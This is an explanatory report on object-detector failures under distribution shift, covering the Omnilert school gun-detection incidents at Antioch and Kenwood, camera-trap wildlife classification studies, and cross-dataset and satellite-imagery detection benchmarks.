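The district and the company explained this differently. Musa reports for CNN that district officials said the student was too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, says in Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* that the gun was not visible and that the software had not failed to recognize it. According to a later company statement in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of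 the room. Omnilert believed the student had kept the gun hidden until he entered the cafeteria.

If that account is right, the detector had no picture of the gun to get wrong. A benchmark would not even count the miss, because annotators can only draw boxes around objects that appear in an image. A school cares about a different kind of recall, the share of all drawn guns that lead to an alert:

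$$\text{recall of the whole system} = v \times r$$

Here v is the share of drawn guns that appear on a camera running the software, and r is the detector's recall on those guns. If v is 50% and r is 95%, the detector will catch only 47.5% of the guns drawn in the building.

The district's explanation is more compatible with a recognition failure, since a distant gun may be in the frame but too small to identify. Suppose a camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide and has a 90-degree field of view. A handgun 20 centimetres long, seen side-on, covers about 38 pixels at 5 metres and about 10 pixels at 20 metres. (These are assumed figures, not the specifications of Antioch's cameras.) Wang's results for small heads showed that small objects are hard to detect even without distribution shift, so a miss at long range would not show that the detector had adapted badly to Antioch.

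Omnilert says that the same cafeteria camera and several others triggered alerts when police arrived with their guns drawn, which is the best evidence in its favor. District spokesman Sean Braisted also said the system had detected officers' guns. The software was therefore running and could recognize at least some guns on Antioch's cameras. But neither statement gives the number of police guns that appeared on camera without causing an alert, so the detector's recall can't be calculated from them.

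Antonyous Henin, one of the injured students, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system in May 2026. His complaint, as quoted in NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*, alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known that camera placement, distance, angle, lighting and visibility could make the system miss a gun. Henin also alleges that Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website after the shooting, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. Matthews notes that no court has established these claims.

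Both sides agree that camera placement limits what the system can detect. Omnilert says the district is responsible for choosing the cameras, while Henin's lawyers argue that the company sold the system without adequately disclosing its limits. The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added a second weapons-detection system, made by Evolv.

### The alert at Kenwood

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood with three friends after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. Maryland's Inspector General for Education later investigated. According to the findings, quoted in The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the image showed Allen holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, at a slight angle and extending just beyond his fingers. The Inspector General attributed the alert to the position and angle of his hand, rather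 than to the bag alone.

The software gave the detection a confidence of 90%, according to the complaint the four students filed in November 2026. Omnilert's monitoring staff thought the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it within seconds. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
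| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's assigned police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers, according to the complaint |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The dispatch time comes from IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, which summarises the complaint, and the other times come from the school district.

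The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken with police. She had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge it. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. According to the complaint, she also sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert. The district at first said that she had followed protocol. It later clarified, according to The Banner, that administrators should work directly with central security staff.

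By the time the first officer arrived, the report was of "a suspicious person with a weapon". *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the students' account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They handcuffed and searched all four and found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." The police department said its officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

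Omnilert told CBS News (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*) that the system had "operated as designed", by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. This defence is partly fair, because the district's reviewers caught the mistake in about two minutes, and the police would not have come if everyone had acted on the cancellation. The Inspector General also found weaknesses in the school system's procedures. But Omnilert's staff had already reviewed the image and passed it on, so one of the two human checks had failed.

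After the students sued, Omnilert apologised. It told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that it sends anything that could be a gun to trained reviewers because missing a real one is the worst possible outcome. This supports setting a low confidence threshold, but the policy works only if the reviewers' decisions reach everyone who received the alert. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the Inspector General's warning that the school system loses control of an alert once the police become involved.

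Most remedies that officials and lawyers have proposed concern this step. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. In *Omnilert Litigation*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, calls for cancellations to be logged automatically in the police dispatch system and for dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, sends alerts only to its security team, who decide whether to involve the police.

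### What the alert counts measure

Other false alarms have been reported besides the one at Kenwood. The AI Incident Database lists another Omnilert alert at Parkville High, and Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* describes a lockdown after a rival product, ZeroEyes, wrongly flagged a clarinet as a weapon. These incidents don't show how often such mistakes happen, but the Inspector General's report contains some counts.

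Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that went on to Baltimore County's schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required notifying the police.

The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says that 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews cautions that the report does not necessarily support this, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Whether flagging a replica counts as an error depends on the definition of "gun". A detector trained to find gun-shaped objects is right to flag a realistic toy, but police need to know whether the object can fire. Charles County's security director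 told The Banner that his district had no false positives, but he also described contacting parents when students were playing with toy weapons. He may count those alerts as correct, so his figure may not be comparable with Baltimore County's.

Low precision is expected when the target is this rare, as with helmets in the supermarket, and a large district can get false alarms every day even if the detector makes very few mistakes per camera. Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, says that Baltimore County gets 12 false positives a day. That would be about 8,800 over two years, which fits The Banner's report of thousands of alerts. If Engel's figure refers to alerts that reach the district, and these are 4% of what the software flags, the software flags about 300 objects a day. The district says the system uses more than 7,000 cameras, so each one would produce a flag about once every 23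 days.

None of these counts measures how many guns the detector misses, because a missed gun produces no alert. Someone has to discover the miss another way, as happened at Antioch. The counts also don't show whether Omnilert's reviewers ever discard an image of a real gun among the 96% they filter out.

### How far distribution shift explains the errors

If the gun at Antioch was never in view, as the company says, the miss did not involve a distribution shift in the detector's input. The district's explanation could involve one if the training images mostly showed guns at closer range, but distance alone could also have caused the miss.

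Kenwood is a better candidate for a failure caused by a new setting. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The alert came about forty minutes after sunset, so a detector trained mainly on daylight images might have performed poorly. A shiny, crumpled bag in a closed hand might also have been a hard negative that its training images lacked. But the picture may just have been ambiguous. An Omnilert spokesman said it looks like a gun to most people even when they know it is not one. If the picture was ambiguous, the detector could have made the same mistake with a camera and lighting like those in its training images.

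People who saw the image disagree about this. Allen, who says police showed it to him, told The Banner that it looked like a bag of chips and nothing like a gun. The district's reviewers also rejected the alert quickly, but Omnilert had sent a short video with it, which may have made the object easier to identify. The Banner reports that Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outside researchers cannot check how ambiguous it is or run another detector on it.

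The 90% score doesn't show whether the object was unfamiliar to the detector or a familiar lookalike, because detectors can give high scores to both. Nor does it necessarily mean a 90% chance of a gun where guns are so rare. It does suggest that a higher threshold would have been a risky fix, because with a threshold above 90% the detector would also miss any real gun with a lower score.

Allen's family suspects that race played a part in the alert. The Inspector General found no bias, and The Banner reports that the software considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. But the detector could still make more mistakes on dark-skinned hands in poor light if its training images contained few of them, even without using race as an input. Checking this would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups under similar conditions.

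A controlled test could distinguish distribution shift from a general weakness. Researchers could film people holding crisp packets, phones and replica guns under Kenwood's cameras, and at the same distances in scenes like those in the training images. A higher error rate at Kenwood would point to distribution shift, while similar rates in both places would suggest that the detector has trouble with these objects anywhere. The test would require access to the software and a description of its training images, which neither Omnilert's statements on the two incidents nor the published accounts of the Inspector General's findings provide.

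A foundation model could in principle provide another check on the detector's alerts. Its pretraining data may have included many crisp packets, which could help it reject an image like Kenwood's if the picture contains enough detail. If it removed 90% of false alerts and kept 95% of real guns, Baltimore County's 12 false alerts a day would fall to about one, but the system would miss one in twenty of the real guns it now catches. The extra check could not recover a gun the detector had missed, and no model could have found one outside the view of Antioch's cafeteria camera.

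## Wildlife cameras at new locations

Wildlife researchers can run the controlled comparison that is missing for the gun detector. Ecologists monitor animals with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when something warm or moving passes. The background at each camera barely changes, no photographer chooses the framing, and cameras in the same region mostly photograph the same species. If a model does worse at a new camera nearby, unfamiliar species are unlikely to be the reason.

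### Ten familiar locations and ten new ones

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 animal classes such as coyote, bobcat and bird. They picked nine locations at random for testing and a tenth for validation (deciding when to stop training), and trained no model on images from these ten. At the other ten locations, they used most images from even days for training and those from odd days as the familiar-location test. Alternating days kept seasonal changes in vegetation from skewing the comparison.

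Beery and colleagues trained two classifiers, both pretrained on ImageNet, to identify the species. One used the whole image, and the other used a crop around the animal, taken from a hand-drawn box. The team also trained Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector described earlier, after pretraining on COCO. A detected box counted as correct if its IoU with a labelled animal was at least 0.5. Because the cameras take bursts of up to five frames, the team scored each model on single frames and also on its most confident prediction in each burst.

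| Task | Measure | Familiar locations | New locations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the species, whole image | error | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Same, best frame of a burst | error | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Name the species, cropped image | error | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Same, best frame of a burst | error | 7.1% | 15.8% |
| Draw a box around the animal | mAP | 77.1% | 70.2% |
| Same, best frame of a burst | mAP | 84.8% | 84.1% |

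The classifiers made more than twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones. Cropping halved the increase in error, from 22 percentage points to 11, but it also lowered the error at familiar locations, so the relative increase was no smaller. The detector lost about 7 points at new locations on single frames and less than 1 point on bursts. Its extra misses therefore seem to come mostly from difficult frames, such as dark or blurred ones, when another frame in the burst is clearer. The classifiers also did better with bursts, but their error still roughly doubled at new locations.

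More training images from the same cameras hardly improved accuracy at new locations. In a supplementary experiment on cropped images, it was 80.6% with a quarter of the images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Lines fitted to the error for each species suggest that a classifier needs about 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new locations as it does with 500 at familiar ones. The points scatter widely around those lines, so the twentyfold difference is a rough estimate.

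The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the background. The cameras differ in their angle, their distance from the animals, and whether they use infrared light or a white flash at night. The new locations may also be harder, in which case even a model trained there would make more errors.

### How a background becomes a shortcut

Beery and colleagues give an example in which a commercial recognition service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included no animal. A model that relies on grass to recognize cows has learned a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the correct label in the training data but is not part of what defines the class.

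Camera traps make such shortcuts easy to learn because each location has its own mix of species. Suppose one camera overlooks a dry stream bed and photographs 19 bobcats for every coyote. In one blurred night picture, the animal's outline favours coyote by 4 to 1. If we treat the two clues as independent, we can multiply the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{bobcat})}{P(\text{coyote})} = \frac{19}{1} \times \frac{1}{4} = 4.75$$

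The probability of a bobcat is therefore 83%, which is correct for this camera because 83% of such blurred pictures there show bobcats.

Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on pictures like these, whether the network uses the animal's ears or the stream bed to do so. The stream bed is the easier cue because it looks much the same in every frame and is visible even when the animal is dark or half hidden. Once the network uses the stream bed, its error is small on most pictures from that camera, so further training does little to teach it the finer differences between the two animals. The shortcut also improves its score when it is tested on pictures from other days at the same camera.

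If the network is moved to another dry stream bed, where bobcats and coyotes are equally common, the correct probability of coyote for the same blurred outline is 80%. The network still gives bobcat 83%, because it learned how common bobcats were at the first camera and applies that frequency wherever the background looks similar. Here p(y) differs from camera to camera, and the network has used the background to learn a separate p(y) for each.

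It is unclear how much of the measured drop comes from this mechanism. The smaller drop on cropped images is consistent with it, but cropping also removes the need to find a small animal in a large picture. A direct test would place the same animal in front of different backgrounds. Some errors have more to do with the animals themselves. At a new location, one classifier repeatedly confused bobcats with domestic cats, and it misidentified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon.

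### Why an animal is easier to find than to name

The background is much less useful for a detector that only has to separate animals from everything else. The same stream bed appears in training with a bobcat, with a coyote and with no animal, so recognizing the stream bed is not enough to tell whether an animal is there. The negative examples for a detector like Faster R-CNN also come from other parts of the same photograph as the animal, so training would penalize the detector for giving every patch of stream bed a high score.

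Detecting animals without identifying their species is also easier to learn. Every labelled bobcat, deer and bird is an example of the same class, and the detector doesn't need the details that separate a bobcat from a domestic cat. It may find a species missing from its training data if the animal looks enough like the others.

A detector can still mistake a rock or stump at a new camera for an animal if the training images had nothing like it, and animals can still be too small, dark or camouflaged to find. Beery and colleagues' detectors were far from reliable enough to run unattended, because at 95% recall on single frames their precision would have been about 1%.

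### More cameras and rarer species

Beery and colleagues trained on only ten locations and expected the gap to narrow with many more. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts, includes a much larger camera-trap task called iWildCam. It has 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries. Models assign each image one of 182 labels, including "empty", but do not draw boxes.

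Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training and 48 to the main test. A second test used images that the training cameras took on different days. The researchers removed test images of species that never appeared in training, so the task stayed the same.

The main score is macro F1. For each label, F1 combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each label equally, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. This matters because about a third of the images are empty, and the rarest species are often the ones conservationists most need to monitor.

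After ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, scored 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones. Its accuracy over all images fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. Accuracy mostly reflects empty frames and common animals, so a survey team relying on it alone could miss how badly the model does on many rarer species.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed for distribution shift. CORAL pushes the network's features to have similar averages and correlations at every camera. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features that would need a different final classifier for each camera. Group DRO concentrates training on the camera where the model performs worst.

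| Training method | Macro F1, familiar cameras | Macro F1, new cameras |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 |

Only CORAL beat ordinary training at new cameras, by less than 2 points, and it scored 3.5 points lower at familiar ones. IRM had a gap of 7 points between familiar and new cameras, but the gap was small only because IRM scored poorly at both. Across the benchmark, these methods generally failed to improve on ordinary training, with one clear exception, a dataset of online comments.

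CORAL's gain may be small because it forces features from different cameras to match. If one camera sees mostly turkeys and another mostly impala, their features should differ, and making them match can remove information about the species as well as the place. For IRM, Koh and colleagues suspect a flaw in how the standard implementation estimates its penalty when a camera has few images.

The size of the gap also depends on which cameras are in the test. On a separate group of 32 new cameras, used to choose settings, the ordinary model scored 37.4, about 6 points more than in the main test. Macro F1 covers only the labels present in each group, so a few rare species can change the score. Some labels are also wrong, for instance when an ecologist labels a whole burst with an animal that has left by the last frame. Koh and colleagues still expect a large gap to remain in a stricter comparison,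 with a model trained and tested on the same new cameras, but they did not run one.

### CLIP on the same cameras

*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP, a model with much broader pretraining, does better on iWildCam. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and in zero-shot use it compares each image with a short description of each label. It scored only 8.7 at familiar cameras and 11.0 at new ones. CLIP had trained on neither group, so the "familiar" cameras were also new to it. Both scores are so low that the lack of a drop is no advantage.

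Training on the iWildCam images made CLIP far more useful. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the image part of CLIP and a new final layer. FLYP, a method from Goyal and colleagues, instead turns each label into a caption and continues training CLIP as it was originally trained, on images paired with captions. This updates both the image and text parts. Goyal and colleagues compared their best result with those on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

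| Model | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| PNASNet, ordinary training | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, only the final layer trained | 44.5 | 31.1 | 13.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 13.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 | 16.6 |
| ViT-L, ordinary fine-tuning | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
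| CLIP ViT-L, FLYP | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |

ViT-B/16 is a smaller network design than ViT-L, and the model in the last row uses an average of the fine-tuned and original weights. The strongest fine-tuned CLIP models scored well above the ResNet-50 at both familiar and new cameras, but the gap between the two settings hardly narrowed. The best model did about as well at new cameras as the ResNet-50 did at familiar ones, but it still scored about 14 points lower at new cameras than at its training cameras.

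The gains may not all come from CLIP's pretraining, because the models also differ in size and design. PNASNet, an image classifier without CLIP's caption training, did better at new cameras than the smaller CLIP model with FLYP. The best CLIP model scored 59.9 at familiar cameras and 46.0 at new ones. A rough effective-robustness calculation, which draws a straight line through the ResNet-50 and PNASNet scores, predicts about 48 at new cameras for a model with the same score at familiar ones. Two models are too few for a reliable trend line, but these figures are no evidence that CLIP is more robust than its familiar-camera score would predict.

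A newer method is designed to preserve more of what CLIP learned in pretraining. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, first train a second network to break CLIP's image features into simpler ones, such as "ladder" or "red paint". During fine-tuning, they penalize CLIP for using simple features that the original model did not use for that image. Fine-tuning can still change how much weight a feature gets, but the penalty discourages new ones, which might include cues tied to a particular camera. Morelli and colleagues report that the method matches or beats the best earlier ones on ImageNet and its shifted versions. They did not use camera-trap images in those tests, so the results don't show whether the method narrows the gap at new cameras.

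### Finding first and naming second

Ecologists often divide the work between two models. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed using a general animal detector everywhere and training a species classifier on a smaller set of labelled images from each new region. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes a contest in which entrants could use an early version of such a detector. The test images came from a new region with a partly different set of species.

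The best-known detector of this kind is MegaDetector, which draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles. Its co-creator Dan Morris, quoted in *GreenCrossingAI* (2025), says that people mainly use it to remove blank images from large surveys. Unlike CLIP, MegaDetector is trained for a narrow task, using images from varied locations. Its output stays useful when the species change, because only the classifier run after it needs new labels.

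Koh and colleagues left MegaDetector out of their iWildCam experiments, even though leading entrants in the original contest had used it to crop images. Its training images are not public, which makes controlled comparisons difficult.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) tested the two-step approach on images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The main system, DeepFaune-SSA, uses MegaDetector to find each animal, crops the image around it, and passes the crop to a classifier for 33 kinds of African animal. Fergus built the classifier by fine-tuning DINOv3, a large vision model pretrained without human labels, on 52,292 regional images. None came from the three test collections.

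The three competing models were SpeciesNet, YOLOv10x and YOLO26x. SpeciesNet also starts with MegaDetector, but its classifier covers more than 2,000 labels from around the world. The two YOLO models detect and classify animals in a single step and were trained on the same regional images as DeepFaune-SSA.

| System | Images where it found an animal | Images with the right species |
| --- | --- | --- |
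| DeepFaune-SSA | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| SpeciesNet | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x | 75.5% | 54.7% |

DeepFaune-SSA's accuracy stayed between 89% and 92% in desert, savanna and woodland, so it probably doesn't depend on the background of any one habitat. Many of its mistakes involved similar animals in infrared night pictures, such as impala labelled as duiker.

Fergus emphasizes that the single-step detectors missed about a quarter of the animals, but their naming errors matter at least as much. They correctly named 72% of the animals they found, against about 92% for DeepFaune-SSA. If YOLOv10x had found 98.4% of the animals and still named 72% of them correctly, its score would have risen from 56% to about 71%. Naming errors would account for the remaining 19-point gap with DeepFaune-SSA.

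Fergus attributes the advantage to the two-step design because the training data were the same. The regional images were the same, but MegaDetector had also trained on millions of images from many other projects, and the classifier benefited from DINOv3's pretraining. Separating the effect of the design from that of the extra data would require training an animal-only detector on the same 52,292 images. Fergus also checked the test images for overlap only with the regional training set, so if MegaDetector's training images included any from these sites, both systems that use it would have an advantage.

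SpeciesNet's low score is partly due to the scoring rule. For about 32% of images, it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as errors because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. Counting them as correct would raise the score to about 85%, and labels this broad might be enough for a team sorting survey pictures.

None of these figures shows how much performance drops from familiar to new sites. DeepFaune-SSA's classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.991 on held-out images from the projects that supplied its training data, and the complete system reached 0.902 in the three new countries. But only the second score includes the detector's misses, because the classifier was tested on crops around animals that had already been found. The held-out images also came from cameras that the classifier had not trained on, so neither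 score measures performance at familiar cameras.

The test also used only images labelled with one of the animals on DeepFaune-SSA's list, so it measures how often each system misses or misnames an animal, but not how often it raises a false alarm over moving grass. A third of the pictures from a real camera may be empty, and people could stop reading the alerts if too many are false.

Both kinds of error matter at a site in Kenya run by Project PARC, which works to reduce conflict between people and elephants. When the site's software detects an elephant, an alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well shared with the local community. The site uses YOLO26x, the single-step detector that found no animal in about a quarter of Fergus's test images. Fergus suggests the site could switch to the two-step system.

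## Detectors tested across driving, everyday and satellite images

The camera-trap tests moved models between cameras of the same kind. A detector trained on a public dataset may face a larger change, such as from everyday photographs to the view from a moving car. Researchers often measure these changes by training on one dataset and testing on another. Besides showing different scenes, each dataset has its own class names and rules about what to box.

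### One detector design on four datasets

In January 2026, researchers published scores for four Faster R-CNN detectors, each trained on a different public dataset and then tested on all four datasets without further training. The detectors used the same backbone design (ResNet-50) and training settings.

Cityscapes and BDD100K are narrow datasets of driving scenes, with 8 and 10 classes such as car, bus and person. BDD100K is more varied than Cityscapes because it includes night, rain and snow. The other two datasets, COCO and Objects365, are broad, with 80 and 365 object classes in many kinds of scene.

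The scores below are mAP averaged over IoU levels from 0.50 to 0.95, counting only classes that the training and test datasets share.

| Tested on | Trained on COCO | Trained on Objects365 | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on BDD100K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 0.376 | 0.286 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Objects365 | 0.046 | 0.198 | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| Cityscapes | 0.206 | 0.268 | 0.402 | 0.275 |
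| BDD100K | 0.131 | 0.103 | 0.025 | 0.298 |

Each row includes a "home" detector, trained on the dataset the test images come from. Its score gives some idea of how hard those images are, which a raw drop between two sites does not. The COCO detector scored 0.206 on Cityscapes, about half the home detector's 0.402. The Cityscapes detector scored 0.015 on COCO, compared with 0.376 for the home detector.

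### Two readings of the same table

These figures follow the headings of the published table, which lists training sets across the top and test sets down the side. In much of their discussion, the researchers swap the two. They call Cityscapes the most transferable training set and give 0.268 as the score of a detector trained on Cityscapes and tested on Objects365, but according to the headings, that detector was trained on Objects365 and tested on Cityscapes.

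The headings and the discussion support opposite main findings. If the headings are correct, detectors trained on broad data work fairly well on driving scenes, while detectors trained on driving scenes mostly fail on broad data. If the discussion is correct, the detectors trained on broad data are the ones that fail.

The headings are more likely to be right than the discussion. According to the paper's abstract, the worst failures occur when a detector moves from narrow data to broad data. The researchers also describe sample pictures in which the Objects365 detector does well on Cityscapes, which fits a score of 0.268 much better than one of 0.020. A later table on label matching also lists 0.268 for that pair. If the discussion were right, a detector trained on eight kinds of street object would have scored 0.268 on Objects365, compared with 0.198 for the detector trained on Objects365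 itself. That would be surprising, though it is possible because the two scores cover different classes.

Still, the paper's conclusion follows the reversed reading, so the paper contradicts itself on its central result. This report follows the headings, but the grid is weaker evidence because the text and table disagree.

### Why broad training data travels better

On the two driving datasets, the broad detectors reached between 35% and 67% of the home detector's score. On the two broad datasets, the driving detectors reached 4%, 5%, 10% and 52%. These percentages are rough because the home scores cover every class in the dataset, while the other detectors' scores can cover fewer. On COCO, for example, the home detector's 0.376 is an average over 80 classes, while the Cityscapes detector's 0.015 covers at most eight.

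A likely reason for the difference is that COCO includes some street scenes, so a detector trained on it has learned something about cars and pedestrians before it is tested on driving images. Cityscapes has no indoor scenes, so a detector trained on it has learned what "background" looks like only from roads, pavements and buildings. As with the yellow cap on the building site, nothing in its training lowers the score of an indoor object that resembles a bus.

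In *A Study on the Robustness of Object Detectors in Aqua-Farming*, Biswas, Khairate and colleagues (2025) ran a fish-farming detector on COCO images and measured a false-positive rate of about 56%. They tried retraining it with images from outside the farm and, separately, updating only its biases (the constants that a network adds at each layer). Retraining with outside images reduced false positives the most, but it did not guarantee consistently high performance on the farm's own images.

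Scores also differed widely within each type of dataset. The BDD100K detector scored 0.275 on Cityscapes, but the Cityscapes detector scored only 0.025 on BDD100K, even though both datasets show roads and all eight Cityscapes classes are also in BDD100K. Similarly, the Objects365 detector did far better on COCO than the COCO detector did on Objects365. In both pairs, training on the more varied dataset worked better. Size may also matter, because Cityscapes is by far the smallest of the four datasets.

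One result doesn't fit this pattern. On Objects365, the BDD100K detector scored 0.102 and the COCO detector only 0.046, although COCO is much closer to Objects365 in subject matter. The COCO detector may have been tested on a harder set of classes. BDD100K shares at most ten classes with Objects365, mainly people and vehicles, whereas COCO can share many more, including household objects that may be small and hard to find.

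Similarity between training and test images also matters, even when the training images are varied. *Simple multi-dataset detection* (2021) trained detectors on COCO, Objects365 and two other datasets, separately and together, then tested them on datasets they had not trained on. The Objects365 detector did better than the COCO detector on indoor images, but worse on PASCAL VOC and a dataset of crowds, both of which look more like COCO. Detectors trained on all four datasets did better still, and on VOC they beat a detector trained on VOC itself.

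The January 2026 grid shows that the direction of a move between datasets matters for one detector design. The researchers tested only Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015, so the results don't show how newer designs would behave. Both narrow datasets are about driving, so the results also can't separate the effect of narrow data in general from that of driving data in particular. Repeating the experiment with narrow datasets of shops, farms or factories would help, as would training on equal numbers of images from each source.

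### How much of the loss is in the labels

Public datasets sometimes differ only in what they call a class, such as "motorbike" in one and "motorcycle" in the other. A detector trained on one can then lose credit on the other even when its box is perfect, as with the pickups that one city labels "car" and another "truck".

The researchers behind the grid tried to separate such errors from visual ones in two steps. They first scored each detector only on classes with matching names in both datasets, which gave the figures in the table. Then they allowed approximate matches. CLIP's text encoder turned each class name into a list of numbers, and the researchers measured the similarity between a predicted name ŷ and each name c in the test dataset:

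$$s(\hat y, c) = \cos\big(e(\hat y), e(c)\big)$$

Here e(·) is the encoder's output, and the cosine is close to 1 when two outputs point in nearly the same direction. If the nearest name had a similarity of at least 0.6, it replaced the predicted name, but the boxes stayed the same.

Renaming raised every cross-dataset score, but only by 0.012 to 0.036. The COCO detector's score on Cityscapes rose from 0.206 to 0.235. The Cityscapes detector's score on COCO doubled from 0.015 to 0.030, but was still less than a tenth of the COCO detector's own score on that dataset.

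The researchers also counted how many of the wrong names on correctly placed boxes were close in meaning to the right ones. For the Objects365 detector, 41% were close on BDD100K and 33% on Cityscapes, but for the Cityscapes detector on COCO, only 4% were. A detector with eight street classes has no suitable name for most of what it finds in a living room, so translating its labels better can't help it much.

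Other figures in the paper conflict with these small gains. In the grid, renaming adds about 0.03 to the Objects365 detector's score on each driving dataset, but the table of close names lists gains of 0.25 on BDD100K and 0.15 on Cityscapes. Another table gives this detector an mAP of 0.58 on BDD100K after renaming, almost twice the home detector's 0.298, which seems implausible for a detector that never trained on BDD100K. The smaller gains are more believable, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

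Even if the smaller gains are correct, they may understate the effect of the labels. Cityscapes has separate classes for "person" and "rider", while COCO labels a cyclist as a "person". Renaming cannot fix this mismatch, because "person" is already a Cityscapes class and is therefore matched to itself. Nor can renaming fix differences in annotation rules, such as how far away a car must be before annotators ignore it, or whether they box only the visible part of an object. The gap that remains after renaming therefore reflects a mixture of visual change, different class proportions and different labelling rules.

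Some newer tests vary the class list deliberately. *ODOV* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the visual style and the categories change together. A general-purpose detector may face similar changes in use, but the benchmark does not separate their effects.

### Satellite images from other climates and disasters

Another approach is to divide one dataset by place, so that every part has the same class names and comes from the same labelling project. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli did this in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (2025). Their test, like the camera-trap task in WILDS, involves changes that a working system could easily encounter, unlike the sketches and cartoons in *COCO-O* (2023).

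The researchers built three image collections. The first divides images from around the world into tropical, dry and temperate climate zones, and includes only the 16 object classes with at least 30 examples in every zone. The second contains images of buildings in flooded areas of India and the United States, and the third contains images of buildings hit by hurricanes Florence, Michael, Harvey and Matthew. In the last two, the detector has to draw a box around each building and label it damaged or undamaged.

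Al-Emadi and colleagues trained six kinds of detector on each place separately, then tested them on every place in the same collection. Faster R-CNN was the oldest. DINO is a newer, transformer-based detector (not the DINOv3 model used in the wildlife system). Grounding DINO and GLIP are text-prompted detectors with broader pretraining.

The table gives mAP scores out of 100 for these four, so 7.2 corresponds to 0.072 in the earlier grid. The first number in each cell is the home detector's score, and the second is the average for detectors of the same kind trained on another place in the collection.

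| Test images | Faster R-CNN | DINO | Grounding DINO | GLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tropical zone | 7.2 → 3.9 | 11.0 → 5.6 | 12.9 → 7.5 | 9.8 → 6.3 |
| Dry zone | 7.5 → 6.0 | 9.6 → 8.0 | 10.8 → 10.0 | 8.8 → 8.2 |
| Temperate zone | 7.7 → 3.4 | 11.0 → 5.6 | 13.1 → 7.1 | 9.2 → 5.4 |
| Floods, India | 4.5 → 1.3 | 7.0 → 2.2 | 6.7 → 3.3 | 6.7 → 3.3 |
| Floods, US | 25.5 → 1.8 | 30.8 → 4.3 | 31.3 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 11.9 |
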